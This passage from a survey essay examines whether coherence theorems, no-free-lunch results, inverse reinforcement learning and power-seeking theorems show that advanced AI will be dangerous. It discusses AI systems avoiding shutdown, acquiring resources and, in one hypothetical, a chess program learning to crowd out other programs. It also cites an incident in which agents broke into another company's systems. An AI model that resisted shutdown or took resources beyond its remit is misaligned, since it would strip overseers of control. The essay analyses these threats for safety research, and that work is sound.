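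Suppose a robot can either twitch or stay still at each of three moments, which makes eight possible sequences. Its policy is always to twitch, so *U* gives 1 for each twitch and 0 for each moment of stillness. Twitching three times scores 3, three of the other sequences score 2, three score 1, and staying still throughout scores 0. The robot therefore maximises *U*.

A robot that always stays still also scores 3 under a function that gives 1 for each step it stays still. So does a robot that twitches, stops and twitches again, under a function that gives 1 for each step that matches that sequence. Each of the eight sequences is the best possible under its own function. Someone who learns only that a robot maximises expected utility can't rule out any of them, so the design content is log₂(8/8) = 0 bits.

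One of the researchers who had earlier used this construction pointed out that it needs a correction if the robot can break. Suppose the second twitch would destroy the robot. Twitching twice scores 2, but staying still at the second moment and then twitching ten more times scores 1 + 0 + 10 = 11, so a robot that protects itself would score higher under *U*. The correction is to give 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy, so that staying still at the second moment scores only 1.

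The function *U* need not exist anywhere inside the robot. Shah imagined that the robot's motor controls could simply be connected to a random number generator. Such a robot doesn't try to keep twitching, and if it breaks down, we can write a utility function that assigns 1 to breaking down at that moment. But he agreed that a superintelligent agent that wanted to twitch as much as possible could be a threat.

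The theorem ruled out two patterns in the fruit example because the outcomes there were pieces of fruit. In Shah's construction, utility depends on the whole history. The agent that paid three cents ended with an apple and a history of three trades, and it may have wanted exactly that history. A cycle can't occur if every option includes everything that came before it, because the agent would have to face the same option twice.

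The same move works for Allais's example. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may feel worse than getting nothing in a lottery one was unlikely to win anyway. If these are two different outcomes with different utilities, the two inequalities no longer conflict. The philosopher James Dreier called this fine individuation and worried that it makes the axioms trivial. He proposed asking people whether they had actually drawn the finer distinctions, because their choices alone could never show that they hadn't.

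Shah gave another argument that the theorem can't establish danger. Imagine a universe without chance, in which an AI can predict everything perfectly. The AI would be no less dangerous, but it would have no use for probabilities, which most of the axioms are about. The only remaining requirement would be that its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Nobody would accept that as a reason to think the AI will take over the world.

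Designers lose guidance as well, because any change to what a system does also changes the function *U* it maximises. A rule against proposals that do not change the utility function therefore excludes only proposals that do not change the system's behaviour.

People also often warn that maximising even a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Shah answered that if a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and a designer wrongly gives 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe, the result is a stubbed toe. The broom in the cauldron example does so much damage because its goal is simple and leaves out something important. This is a good reason to worry about goals, but we can't use the theorem to work out which systems have them.

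### Choosing what counts as an outcome

Wentworth accepted that the theorem is trivial when outcomes are whole histories, but thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from this. Coherence theorems start from some notion of resources and outcomes, and resources are limited almost everywhere. He expected the theorems to make real predictions even about an *E. coli* bacterium swimming in search of food. If the predictions failed, biologists would learn something about the bacterium or about how evolution selects.

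Suppose a bacterium spends three units of energy to get a unit of sugar in one place, and passes up a unit of sugar elsewhere that would take two units of energy to get. It could have had the same amount of sugar and one more unit of energy. If sugar and energy are all that matter to its survival, we should expect evolution to remove this kind of waste.

Shah agreed that the theorems have content when we know what counts as a limited resource, which is often obvious when someone studies a concrete system. He also agreed that they have content if we know what a system would do in situations it never encounters. But the argument he was attacking assumes only that the AI is intelligent, and he didn't see how to get either kind of knowledge from that. Wentworth replied that they basically agreed.

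This is a point in favour of general theory, because the premise that gives the theorem content in the bacterium's case is about what the bacterium needs and what its environment supplies, not how it works inside. The same theorem could apply to a trading program or a mouse. But each case needs a new premise, and it is harder to know what an advanced AI will need than what a bacterium needs.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that any single definition of outcomes would work for all agents. His example was an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent has wasted $150 if it cares only about which city it is in, but it may care about the route and like travelling in circles.

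Ngo considered requiring preferences to be about states of the world at a single moment. This would make the circular trip incoherent, but it would also rule out reasonable goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any one moment might not show whether that happened. Even with this requirement, an agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being incoherent, and so can one with strange enough beliefs. Travellers also never return to exactly the same state, if only because they remember the trip.

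As a repair, Dai proposed treating two histories as the same outcome unless some optimisation process in our world, such as a person or a training procedure, is likely to favour one over the other. No such process favours one random pattern of robot twitches over another, so no utility function could single out one pattern, and Shah's construction would fail. Ngo replied that this relies on facts about what people and training procedures favour, and he didn't think coherence arguments added much once we are arguing from those facts.

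In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, from late 2019, Ronny Fernandez looked for the missing content in how we predict a system. He suggested that a system has goals if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot perfectly. A program that models the whole world and searches for the action with the highest *U* makes the same predictions but is much longer, so the robot doesn't count as having a goal. A chess program would usually count, because asking what would win the game is easier than working through the code by hand.

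Shah replied that many people predict a laptop best by treating it as wanting something, yet they shouldn't worry that it will take over the world. Fernandez could answer that the length of the shortest program depends much less on who is predicting. Another commenter's objection is harder to answer. To apply the test to a proposed AI, an engineer would have to work out how the AI behaves and compare that with what a maximiser would do. But if she can work out how it behaves, she can check directly whether it will deceive her.

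### A pressure towards goals

Grace agreed that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, but thought people had read too much into this. Coherence could make some behaviours much more likely even if it rules none out. Finding a utility function that fits a creature's behaviour also doesn't show that the creature is coherent, because coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs.

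Grace imagined a twitching creature called Alex. If Alex has preferences that twitching doesn't serve, and can notice the problem and change itself, it will stop twitching, even though an observer could have explained the twitches perfectly well by assuming that Alex wanted to twitch. Grace compared this with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, and the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars stay parked until the second couple agrees on a destination and drives away.

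Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount that limits the user to evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes that the upgrade added. If the program's real preferences are for a gym membership, a better membership and more money, it has wasted a dollar a week by weighing them differently each time.

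The program might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. Grace thought that such corrections would usually make a system more goal-directed, because it would stop working against itself. Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red ball. It is more likely to settle on a rate of 12 than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. Few processes of this kind would produce a creature whose only aim is to make a particular movement at each moment.

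Grace qualified this argument. AI Impacts notes that an agent will correct itself only if it can detect the incoherence and alter its own preferences, and if the likely loss is large enough to bother with. It must also take the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing money is good. Humans still choose incoherently in Allais's example after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure to become coherent can't be overwhelming.

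In the comments, Grace distinguished weak goals, meaning some drive towards something at least sometimes, from strong goals, meaning the consistent and effective pursuit of outcomes. Grace argued that coherence would push an agent from weak goals towards strong ones. Shah accepted this and said he had been disputing the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. Grace thought the pressure probably disappears for systems that start with no goals. Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested that "imply" in Shah's title had caused some of the confusion, since in ordinary speech it often means "make likely". The title now uses "entail" instead.

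Ngo wasn't satisfied, because he didn't think anyone could say what it means for a real agent to be internally coherent. He compared utility with the health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Health points are obviously related to health, and someone could prove theorems about them, but they don't correspond to anything well defined in a human body. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo answered that such theorems would still be a great achievement if they helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed about that use, but he worried about someone trying to design an artificial liver by giving it as many health points as possible.

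Ngo's liver example describes the engineer's difficulty well. The pressure Grace describes acts on the preferences inside a system, and nobody knows how to find these in a trained network or how strongly they conflict. An engineer who accepts Grace's whole argument would have a reason to expect more consistent behaviour as systems improve, but wouldn't know when to expect it or which of two designs would show less of it.

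### Should designers avoid goals?

Shah drew a lesson for design from his argument. If a superintelligent system can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed, designers could try to build such a system and avoid the dangers that come with goals. People had thought the theorem ruled this out, though it gives no reason to prefer such a design.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, accepted the essay's central argument in her review but didn't think Yudkowsky had made the mistake it corrects. She read him as claiming that if an agent has goals, expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. She added that even this doesn't tell us much without further constraints, which she took as a reason to look for better assumptions than von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

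Kosoy mainly disagreed about what to build. Protecting the world from someone else's unaligned AI would take sophisticated long-term plans, and she thought the ability to make such plans was almost by definition goal-directed. Shah answered with Google Maps, which was also Karnofsky's example of a safe tool. It plans routes well but doesn't try to gain resources. Kosoy replied that Google Maps plans only within a map that its programmers gave it, whereas a system that builds its own model of the world would find that resources and survival are useful.

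Shah said he no longer believed, if he ever had, that avoiding goals was the best approach to alignment. When he wrote the essay, he hadn't expected deep reinforcement learning, which trains large networks on rewards, to produce general AI. He later thought this was more likely, which made goal-directed systems seem more likely too. The change came from evidence about training methods and didn't affect his argument about the theorem.

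One commenter under the essay doubted that theory of this sort helps programmers at all. Superhuman chess programs don't try to shut down other programs to get more computing power, and an hour with the source code would be worth five hours of philosophy. Another commenter then described how a chess program might learn to do exactly that:

1. The program searches ahead through possible moves and stores the positions in memory.
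2. If memory runs out, the operating system closes some program to free more, and it may close a different one.
3. The chess program can now search further and wins more often.
4. Training reinforces the habit of filling up memory early in the game.

The program wouldn't need to know that other programs exist. The story is hypothetical, although the commenter had seen Linux close the wrong program in this way. The sceptic took it as a reason to look at the code, since the story depends on details of memory management and a simple cap on memory would prevent the problem. The sceptic is right about the remedy, but hadn't thought of the problem until someone looked for ways a chess program could gain from closing other programs. The general idea that resources help with almost any goal is a good reason to look for such problems.

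### What training rewards

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2026, in a comment under Shah's essay. He thought Shah's objection missed the point, because if training grades an agent on later outcomes, it will penalise strategies that go in circles. Suppose an agent starts with an apple and a dollar, and training scores it on the fruit and money it has at the end. After ten rounds of the fruit cycle it has an apple and 70 cents, so training will favour agents that refuse the trades.

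An agent could in principle value a history of circular trades above everything else, but Yudkowsky said that training would eliminate such a preference. He thought the same was true of biological organisms, which mostly behave as if they rank their desires. As a practical example, he cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

A reply divided the argument into two parts:

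1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that has to be supplied.
2. If outcomes are what matters to a highly competent agent, it will seek resources and resist interference.

The person replying said Shah's point was only that the argument needs both parts. It is easy to describe desires that don't lead to danger however competently an agent satisfies them, such as a desire to avoid all planning and act at random. They accepted that training can supply the missing reason. Companies now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the AI's answer or finished task is correct, and this favours whatever gets the right result. They expected future AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but stressed that no theorem guarantees it.

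Part of the disagreement was about the term "coherence arguments". Another participant thought it had always covered arguments like Yudkowsky's, and that Shah had refuted an artificially narrow version. The person defending Shah wanted to separate the claim that developers will train AIs on long tasks from the claim that AIs good at such tasks will behave like utility maximisers. The two claims seem logically separate to me, whichever one is called a coherence argument, because someone could accept either and deny the other.

 

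Another example in the argument was a pretend stock market for high-school students who don't care about making fake money and only want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. One answer was that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to anyone who did care about profit. That is true if the market forces out traders who lose their money. Whether an AI's training works like such a market depends on what its developers reward.

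This extra premise is about training, not coherence. Suppose engineers train two copies of the same network to control a robot. They score one copy only on whether a cup of coffee has arrived after an hour, and the other on whether it makes the same movement as a human demonstrator at every step. By Shah's construction, both trained policies maximise expected utility, so the theorem applies equally to both. But only the first scoring method rewards a detour that no demonstrator would take. The second copy may still pick up goals from the people it imitates, but that would also be a result of its training.

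Yudkowsky's premise applies to both transformers and recurrent networks, so it isn't about architecture in the narrow sense. But it holds for only some training methods, which supports the critics' view that guidance has to come from premises about how people build a system. Competition could also supply the missing reason, if companies that train AIs to get results drive out those that don't. That would be a premise about companies. An engineer can act on the premise about training, because she decides what to score and how long to wait before scoring it.

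## No-free-lunch theorems and the inference of human preferences

Yudkowsky's premise limits his argument to systems whose training rewards later outcomes, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems cover every procedure that turns data into predictions, including procedures nobody would want to use. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the best-known of these theorems for learning from examples. If every possible rule behind the data is equally likely, all learners make the same number of mistakes, on average, on cases they haven't seen.

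### Sixteen kinds of meal

Suppose a program has to predict whether a customer will like a meal from four yes/no facts: whether it is hot, spicy or sweet, and whether it contains meat. There are 2⁴ = 16 kinds of meal. A rule assigns "like" or "dislike" to each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules.

The program now sees the customer's answers for 12 of the 16 kinds. Only the rules that match all 12 answers are still possible, and there are 2⁴ = 16 of them, one for each way of answering the other four. Whatever the program predicts for those four meals, one of the 16 rules agrees with it on all four, four rules agree on three, six on two, four on one, and one on none. The average number of correct predictions is therefore

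(1×4 + 4×3 + 6×2 + 4×1 + 1×0) / 16 = 2,

which is half of the four. The calculation comes out the same whichever 12 answers the program saw, so the average over all 65,536 rules is also one half.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the program reached its predictions. If the customer liked all 12 meals, a program that predicts she will like the rest does no better on average than one that predicts she will hate them. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a smaller example with bowls of oatmeal, where three facts give 256 possible rules and six known answers leave four of them.

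The theorem also covers methods for choosing between learners. Engineers often use cross-validation, in which they hold back some of the data, train several learners on the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the held-back data. Wolpert compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst one. The two methods do equally well when averaged over all possible rules.

An engineer can't use this result to choose a learner, so it has zero bits of design content on any list of learners. Like the compression proof, it does rule out a specification, in this case a program that beats guessing on unseen cases whatever the rule turns out to be. Any program that does beat guessing must therefore depend on some assumption about the rule, but the theorem doesn't determine which assumption to make.

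The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. An engineer who tests a system in 12 of the 16 situations it could face, and assumes nothing else about it, learns nothing about the other four.

### Which rules are likely?

The obvious weak point is the equal weighting of rules. In the meal example, it makes the answer for each unseen meal a fresh coin toss, whatever the customer said about the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that it is up to Wolpert to justify it. (Arguments that most of the goals a trained system could have are dangerous also depend on how one weights the possibilities.)

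They keep a weaker claim that needs no weights. Any procedure that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. For example, our program may predict that the customer will like all four unseen meals when she dislikes them all. A program that predicted she would dislike them would then be right every time.

They also point out that many standard methods require the user to supply a model, meaning a set of rules worth considering, as well as data. Suppose the user of the meal program assumes that the customer's answer depends on exactly one of the four facts. That leaves only eight rules, two for each fact, since she may like only the meals with that feature or only the meals without it. Any two of these rules disagree about at least eight kinds of meal, and only four kinds are unseen, so at most one rule can fit all 12 answers. If the assumption is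 true, one rule does fit, and the program gets all four unseen meals right. This gives a reason to prefer a method that picks the rule with the fewest errors over one that picks the rule with the most, but only relative to the model.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, defend the much broader assumption that real data are simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Few possible datasets are simple in this sense. At most one string of bits in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. Weighting all possible datasets equally therefore puts almost all the weight on data with no pattern to learn, whereas real datasets compress well.

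Their experiments suggest that neural networks have this bias toward simplicity too. They converted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, then used the images to train small networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well, although the images had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. The probability that GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned to a number sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. Even the older GPT-2 tended to produce simple sequences before any training, when its parameters were random.

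Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems are "not directly" relevant to building models, and that people shouldn't cite them to argue that machine learning can't be largely automated. This also weakens LeCun's use of the theorems to argue against completely general intelligence. The theorems do rule out a system that is good at every possible problem, but if the problems people care about have a lot in common, one system might still be good at all of them.

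In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) replies that he uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and doesn't recommend it as a belief about the world. Choosing a learner requires an argument that it suits the problems that actually occur, and showing that real problems are not equally likely doesn't provide one. He notes that nobody has formally stated the assumption that would justify cross-validation, although nobody disputes it either.

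Two papers support him on this. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the preference for simplicity in deep learning is a substantive assumption about which models are good, not a neutral principle of method. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the choice of language is part of the assumption. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) still asks which assumption would explain why learning works as well as it does.

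An engineer can make progress without settling this. The evidence for simplicity comes from image networks as well as transformers, so she doesn't need to assume anything about one architecture. She can also test her predictions on held-out data. Learning what people want is harder because there may be nothing to test the inferred preferences against.

### Four explanations of a smoker

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's reward function from their behavior. A reward function uses numbers to represent how much the person values each action in each situation. The approach appeals to alignment researchers because people find it hard to write down their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it has its own no-free-lunch problem.

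The no-free-lunch argument models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour anyway.

For example, suppose Sam always smokes after lunch and always refuses a cigarette after dinner. Let *R* be a reward function that gives 1 for smoking after lunch, 1 for refusing after dinner and 0 for anything else. At least four explanations fit:

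| Explanation | What Sam wants | How Sam chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | *R* | Takes the action with the highest reward | Offer a cigarette after lunch only |
| Minimiser | −*R*, the exact opposite | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Offer a cigarette after dinner only |
| No preferences | Nothing (every action gets 0) | Follows a fixed habit | Nothing in particular |
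| Trying to quit | To refuse both times | Gives in to a craving after lunch | Help Sam refuse after lunch |

All four predict exactly the same behaviour but call for different kinds of help, though most people would guess the last one. The function *R* is built the same way as the one Shah wrote down for the twitching robot. Shah used his to show that having a utility function does little to constrain behaviour, whereas this example shows how little we can learn about a reward function from behaviour.

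Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Sam would do in every situation, so watching Sam for longer would provide no new data to separate the explanations. They also apply an earlier result to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function consistent with Sam's behaviour makes the loss at least half the largest possible.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

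Goldblum and colleagues escaped the original theorem by assuming simplicity, so it is natural to try the same here and choose the pair with the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this fails. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A program that contains any pair fitting Sam's behaviour can compute the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function. The pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
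2. A few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into any of the first three explanations in the table. For the third, they are "ignore the reward and do this".
3. So the first three explanations are all close to the shortest that could fit.

Suppose the behaviour takes a million bits to describe and each conversion takes at most 100 more. Then no pair that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits, and the first three explanations are each at most 1,000,100 bits long, so the true explanation can be at most 200 bits shorter than any of them.

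A similar step gives every explanation an opposite of about the same length. If we reverse both what Sam wants and how Sam chooses, the predictions don't change, and the program needs only a few more instructions. The opposite of "trying to quit" is that Sam wants to smoke both times and has a planner that usually acts against this wish. Simplicity gives us almost no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

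Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is much longer than the first three, because it has to include which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people want would have to include such details. It would also have to settle questions that observers answer differently. American and Indian observers have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices in Allais's example are rational.

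This part is a conjecture, since nobody can yet define a reasonable explanation precisely enough to prove anything about its length. The conjecture matters because the usual preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability with each extra bit. If the true explanation were even ten bits shorter than its rivals, it would be about a thousand times more likely, so showing that the lengths are close isn't enough to show that a wrong explanation is more probable. The conjecture is plausible because the first three explanations contain nothing beyond the behaviour, while the true one has to add a great deal.

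Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann found that the problem remains even if the measure also counts a program's running time. Some people suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the first three explanations but not mixtures of them, such as Sam following a habit on weekdays and maximising *R* at weekends. One could also invent a programming language that expresses the true explanation as a single symbol, but this requires already knowing the true explanation.

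### What preference learning has to assume

The result rules out any system meant to learn what people value from their behaviour alone, with only a general preference for simple explanations. This holds for any architecture, including transformers and recurrent networks, and more data or computing power doesn't help. An engineer who wants a system to learn values from behaviour has to add a premise about how people choose, rather than about the system's architecture.

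Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises "normative assumptions", because they determine what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of them. We constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and our judgements often agree, which couldn't happen if we relied only on behaviour and a preference for simple explanations.

Researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. In the standard form of this assumption, the probability that a person chooses an action *a* is proportional to exp(*β* × the reward of *a*), where *β* measures how reliably they choose well. When *β* is zero they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose the best option.

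Suppose *β* is 1 and Sam now smokes after 73% of lunches. The difference in reward between smoking and refusing is then ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, in favour of smoking. From this premise, the system infers a version of the first explanation in the table. If Sam is trying to quit, that inference is wrong, and watching a thousand more lunches will only make the system more confident in it. The formula allows for random mistakes but treats a mistake that Sam makes most of the time as a preference.

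Developers commonly use the same formula to train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. If raters systematically prefer confident answers to correct ones, confidence counts under the formula as something they value. To deal with this, some researchers estimate particular biases, such as impatience, along with preferences, but they still have to decide in advance which biases to look for.

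A questionable assumption can still be good enough for a narrow task. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Drivers make mistakes, but it is reasonable to assume that most are trying to reach their destination without much trouble. It is much less clear what to assume about the goals behind someone's diet or politics.

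An engineer could avoid the problem by having the system imitate people without working out what they want. This requires no assumption about rationality, but the system also copies people's mistakes and has little basis for deciding what to do when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past behaviour offers little evidence about how buyers would respond to a lower tax. Economists estimated what car buyers wanted and used this to simulate a tax change, which they could not have done by copying buyers' existing behaviour. They predicted that taxing new cars less and petrol more would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

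### What behaviour reveals once people are rational

Recent work examines how much an observer can learn from behaviour after assuming something about the agent's rationality. Even with such an assumption, behaviour usually doesn't determine a single reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers whether an observer can recover the reward from an expert's behaviour and answers: "Without further structure, the answer is no."

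Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding 5 to every reward for Sam's choice after lunch wouldn't change what Sam should do. A more troublesome kind, called potential shaping, comes from moving rewards between the steps of a journey. Suppose a commuter can walk to her office through a park or past a station. If we change her true reward function by subtracting 5 for setting off towards the park and adding 5 for leaving the park for the office, the total for each route stays the same. She therefore behaves the same way, and an observer can't tell which reward function is hers.

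The difference matters once the environment changes. If the city builds a path that lets her set off towards the park and go straight to the office, the altered function still subtracts the first 5 but never adds it back. A system that had learned this function might steer her away from the shortcut. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under a standard version of noisy rationality in a fixed environment, this kind of change to the reward function is the only ambiguity left, apart from rewards in situations the person never reaches.

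Further assumptions can remove this ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) mentions the assumption that rewards depend only on the situation and not on the action, but instead recovers rewards by fixing a reference point for them. Observing people in enough different environments can also help if they are rational, but it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because Sam's planner could produce the same misleading behaviour in every environment.

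The observer also needs to know what people believed and which options they had. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs or constraints that the model leaves out. If a driver avoids a road because she wrongly thinks it is closed, an observer who ignores her beliefs will conclude that she dislikes the road.

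People are often still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, compare two premises about such a person. The first is that the person has "no regret", meaning that the average amount they lose by not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. For example, a viewer might try many kinds of film and settle on thrillers. An observer who always guesses that the viewer's latest choice is the best will do almost as well as the viewer, but can't work out how much the viewer likes everything else. For any method of estimating how much someone likes each option, there is a no-regret learner for whom the average error never shrinks to zero.

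Their second premise is that the viewer becomes noisily rational, with a known *β*. If *β* is 1 and the viewer eventually chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror films 10%, then thrillers are worth ln 2, or about 0.7, more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than horror films. Once the observer fixes the sum of the three rewards, these differences determine each one. The viewer's continued mistakes make this possible, because the premise specifies how often each mistake should happen. An observer learns more from this premise than from the first, but a real person can more easily violate it.

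*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) pursues a weaker goal. In some games, nobody can recover a player's exact reward function from one fixed pair of strategies, so the paper looks for a reward function that leads to approximately the same best responses. It shows that even this is sometimes impossible. For a helper, matching what someone would do may be enough in familiar situations, though it brings back the problem of copying their mistakes.

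### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider evidence that isn't behaviour. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that only a pair of tens could beat. Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She may want to win the money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and be judging his hand by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but she would call under either explanation.

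If Alice were a program, her code could provide evidence about her preferences that her single decision to call can't, as long as its variables mean what their names suggest. A program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls when that chance is above one half, is playing for money. One that estimates the chance from Bob's manner, and calls when it is below one half, is trying to lose.

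Critics of general claims ask for this kind of architecture-specific knowledge, but here the architecture is the brain of the person whose values the system has to learn. Human brains don't have labelled variables, and deciding which patterns of activity count as wanting something would require further assumptions about what wanting is.

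## Claims about most possible goals

The no-free-lunch theorems average over every rule that could have produced the data. Some of the best-known arguments about AI risk similarly average over goals. Their conclusion is that most of the goals an AI system could have would lead it to seek power or deceive people, not that every system would do so.

These arguments grew out of instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it around 2010. A robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips if someone has switched it off, so a robot with either goal has a reason to stay on. Bostrom's list of such things also includes keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. He concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these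 things, even if we know nothing about what they ultimately want.

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, notes that Bostrom moves from the claim that resources would help an agent reach its goal to the claim that the agent will pursue them. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that becoming a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Similarly, a robot whose only goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to gather resources.

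### A fork with four endings

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved theorems about what agents will do. They model the agent's world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. The agent's action in each state determines the probability of each possible next state. Each state has a reward, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate sets how much later rewards count. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

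Suppose an agent can either shut down or go to a junction, where it can choose to go to a workshop, a library or a garden and stay there. If the agent is far-sighted enough, only the reward where it ends up matters. If we draw the rewards for the four endings independently at random from the same range, each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going to the junction is best with probability 3/4.

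Turner and colleagues' proof uses symmetry and doesn't need random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In any of these six, swapping shutdown's reward with that of the workshop, the library or the garden makes going right best. Each of the six assignments that favour going left therefore gives three that favour going right, for a total of 18.

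In the theorems, "most reward functions" means roughly that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the branch with more options as favour the other branch. Each rearrangement counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice, and they add later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

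"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, so going right to the junction counts as seeking power. The paper concludes that in many environments where shutdown is a dead end, far-sighted optimal agents tend to avoid it.

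One of the paper's authors is Shah, who used the twitching robot to argue that any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility. The two results don't conflict, because going left is still best for some reward function, though fewer rearrangements favour it.

### What training has to supply

An engineer wants to know what a trained system will do, and training doesn't draw goals at random. Suppose that nine times in ten, training produces a system that ranks shutdown first, and otherwise it produces one with random goals. Three quarters of the systems with random goals avoid shutdown and none of the others do, so 7.5% of all systems avoid it (0.1 × 0.75).

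| What training produces | Share that avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| Random goals | 75% |
| Shutdown ranked first nine times in ten, random goals otherwise | 7.5% |
| Shutdown ranked last nine times in ten, random goals otherwise | 97.5% |

The theorem is true in every row, so the engineer can't use it to work out which row she is in. If training makes a third of systems rank shutdown first and leaves the rest random, only half of all the systems will avoid shutdown. To predict anything, she needs a premise about what training produces. The premise doesn't have to mention architecture, since a transformer and a recurrent network could belong in the same row.

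The theorem gives her a reason not to leave a system's attitude to shutdown to chance. That is useful, but it doesn't help her choose a training method that gets her into the second row.

### Agents that aren't optimal

Real systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. An agent is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. The settings can be anything that affects what the agent chooses, such as a reward function.

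One example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three endings: a ghost kills the player, or the player gets a cherry or an apple. One agent reads a number from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only if the number is 1. It doesn't maximise anything, but it survives for five of the six numbers. An agent that always walks into the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

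The general result quantifies "most". Suppose that each setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes can be turned into *n* settings that lead to the larger set, with no overlaps. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set. At the fork, *n* is 3 because the reward for shutdown can be swapped with any of three others.

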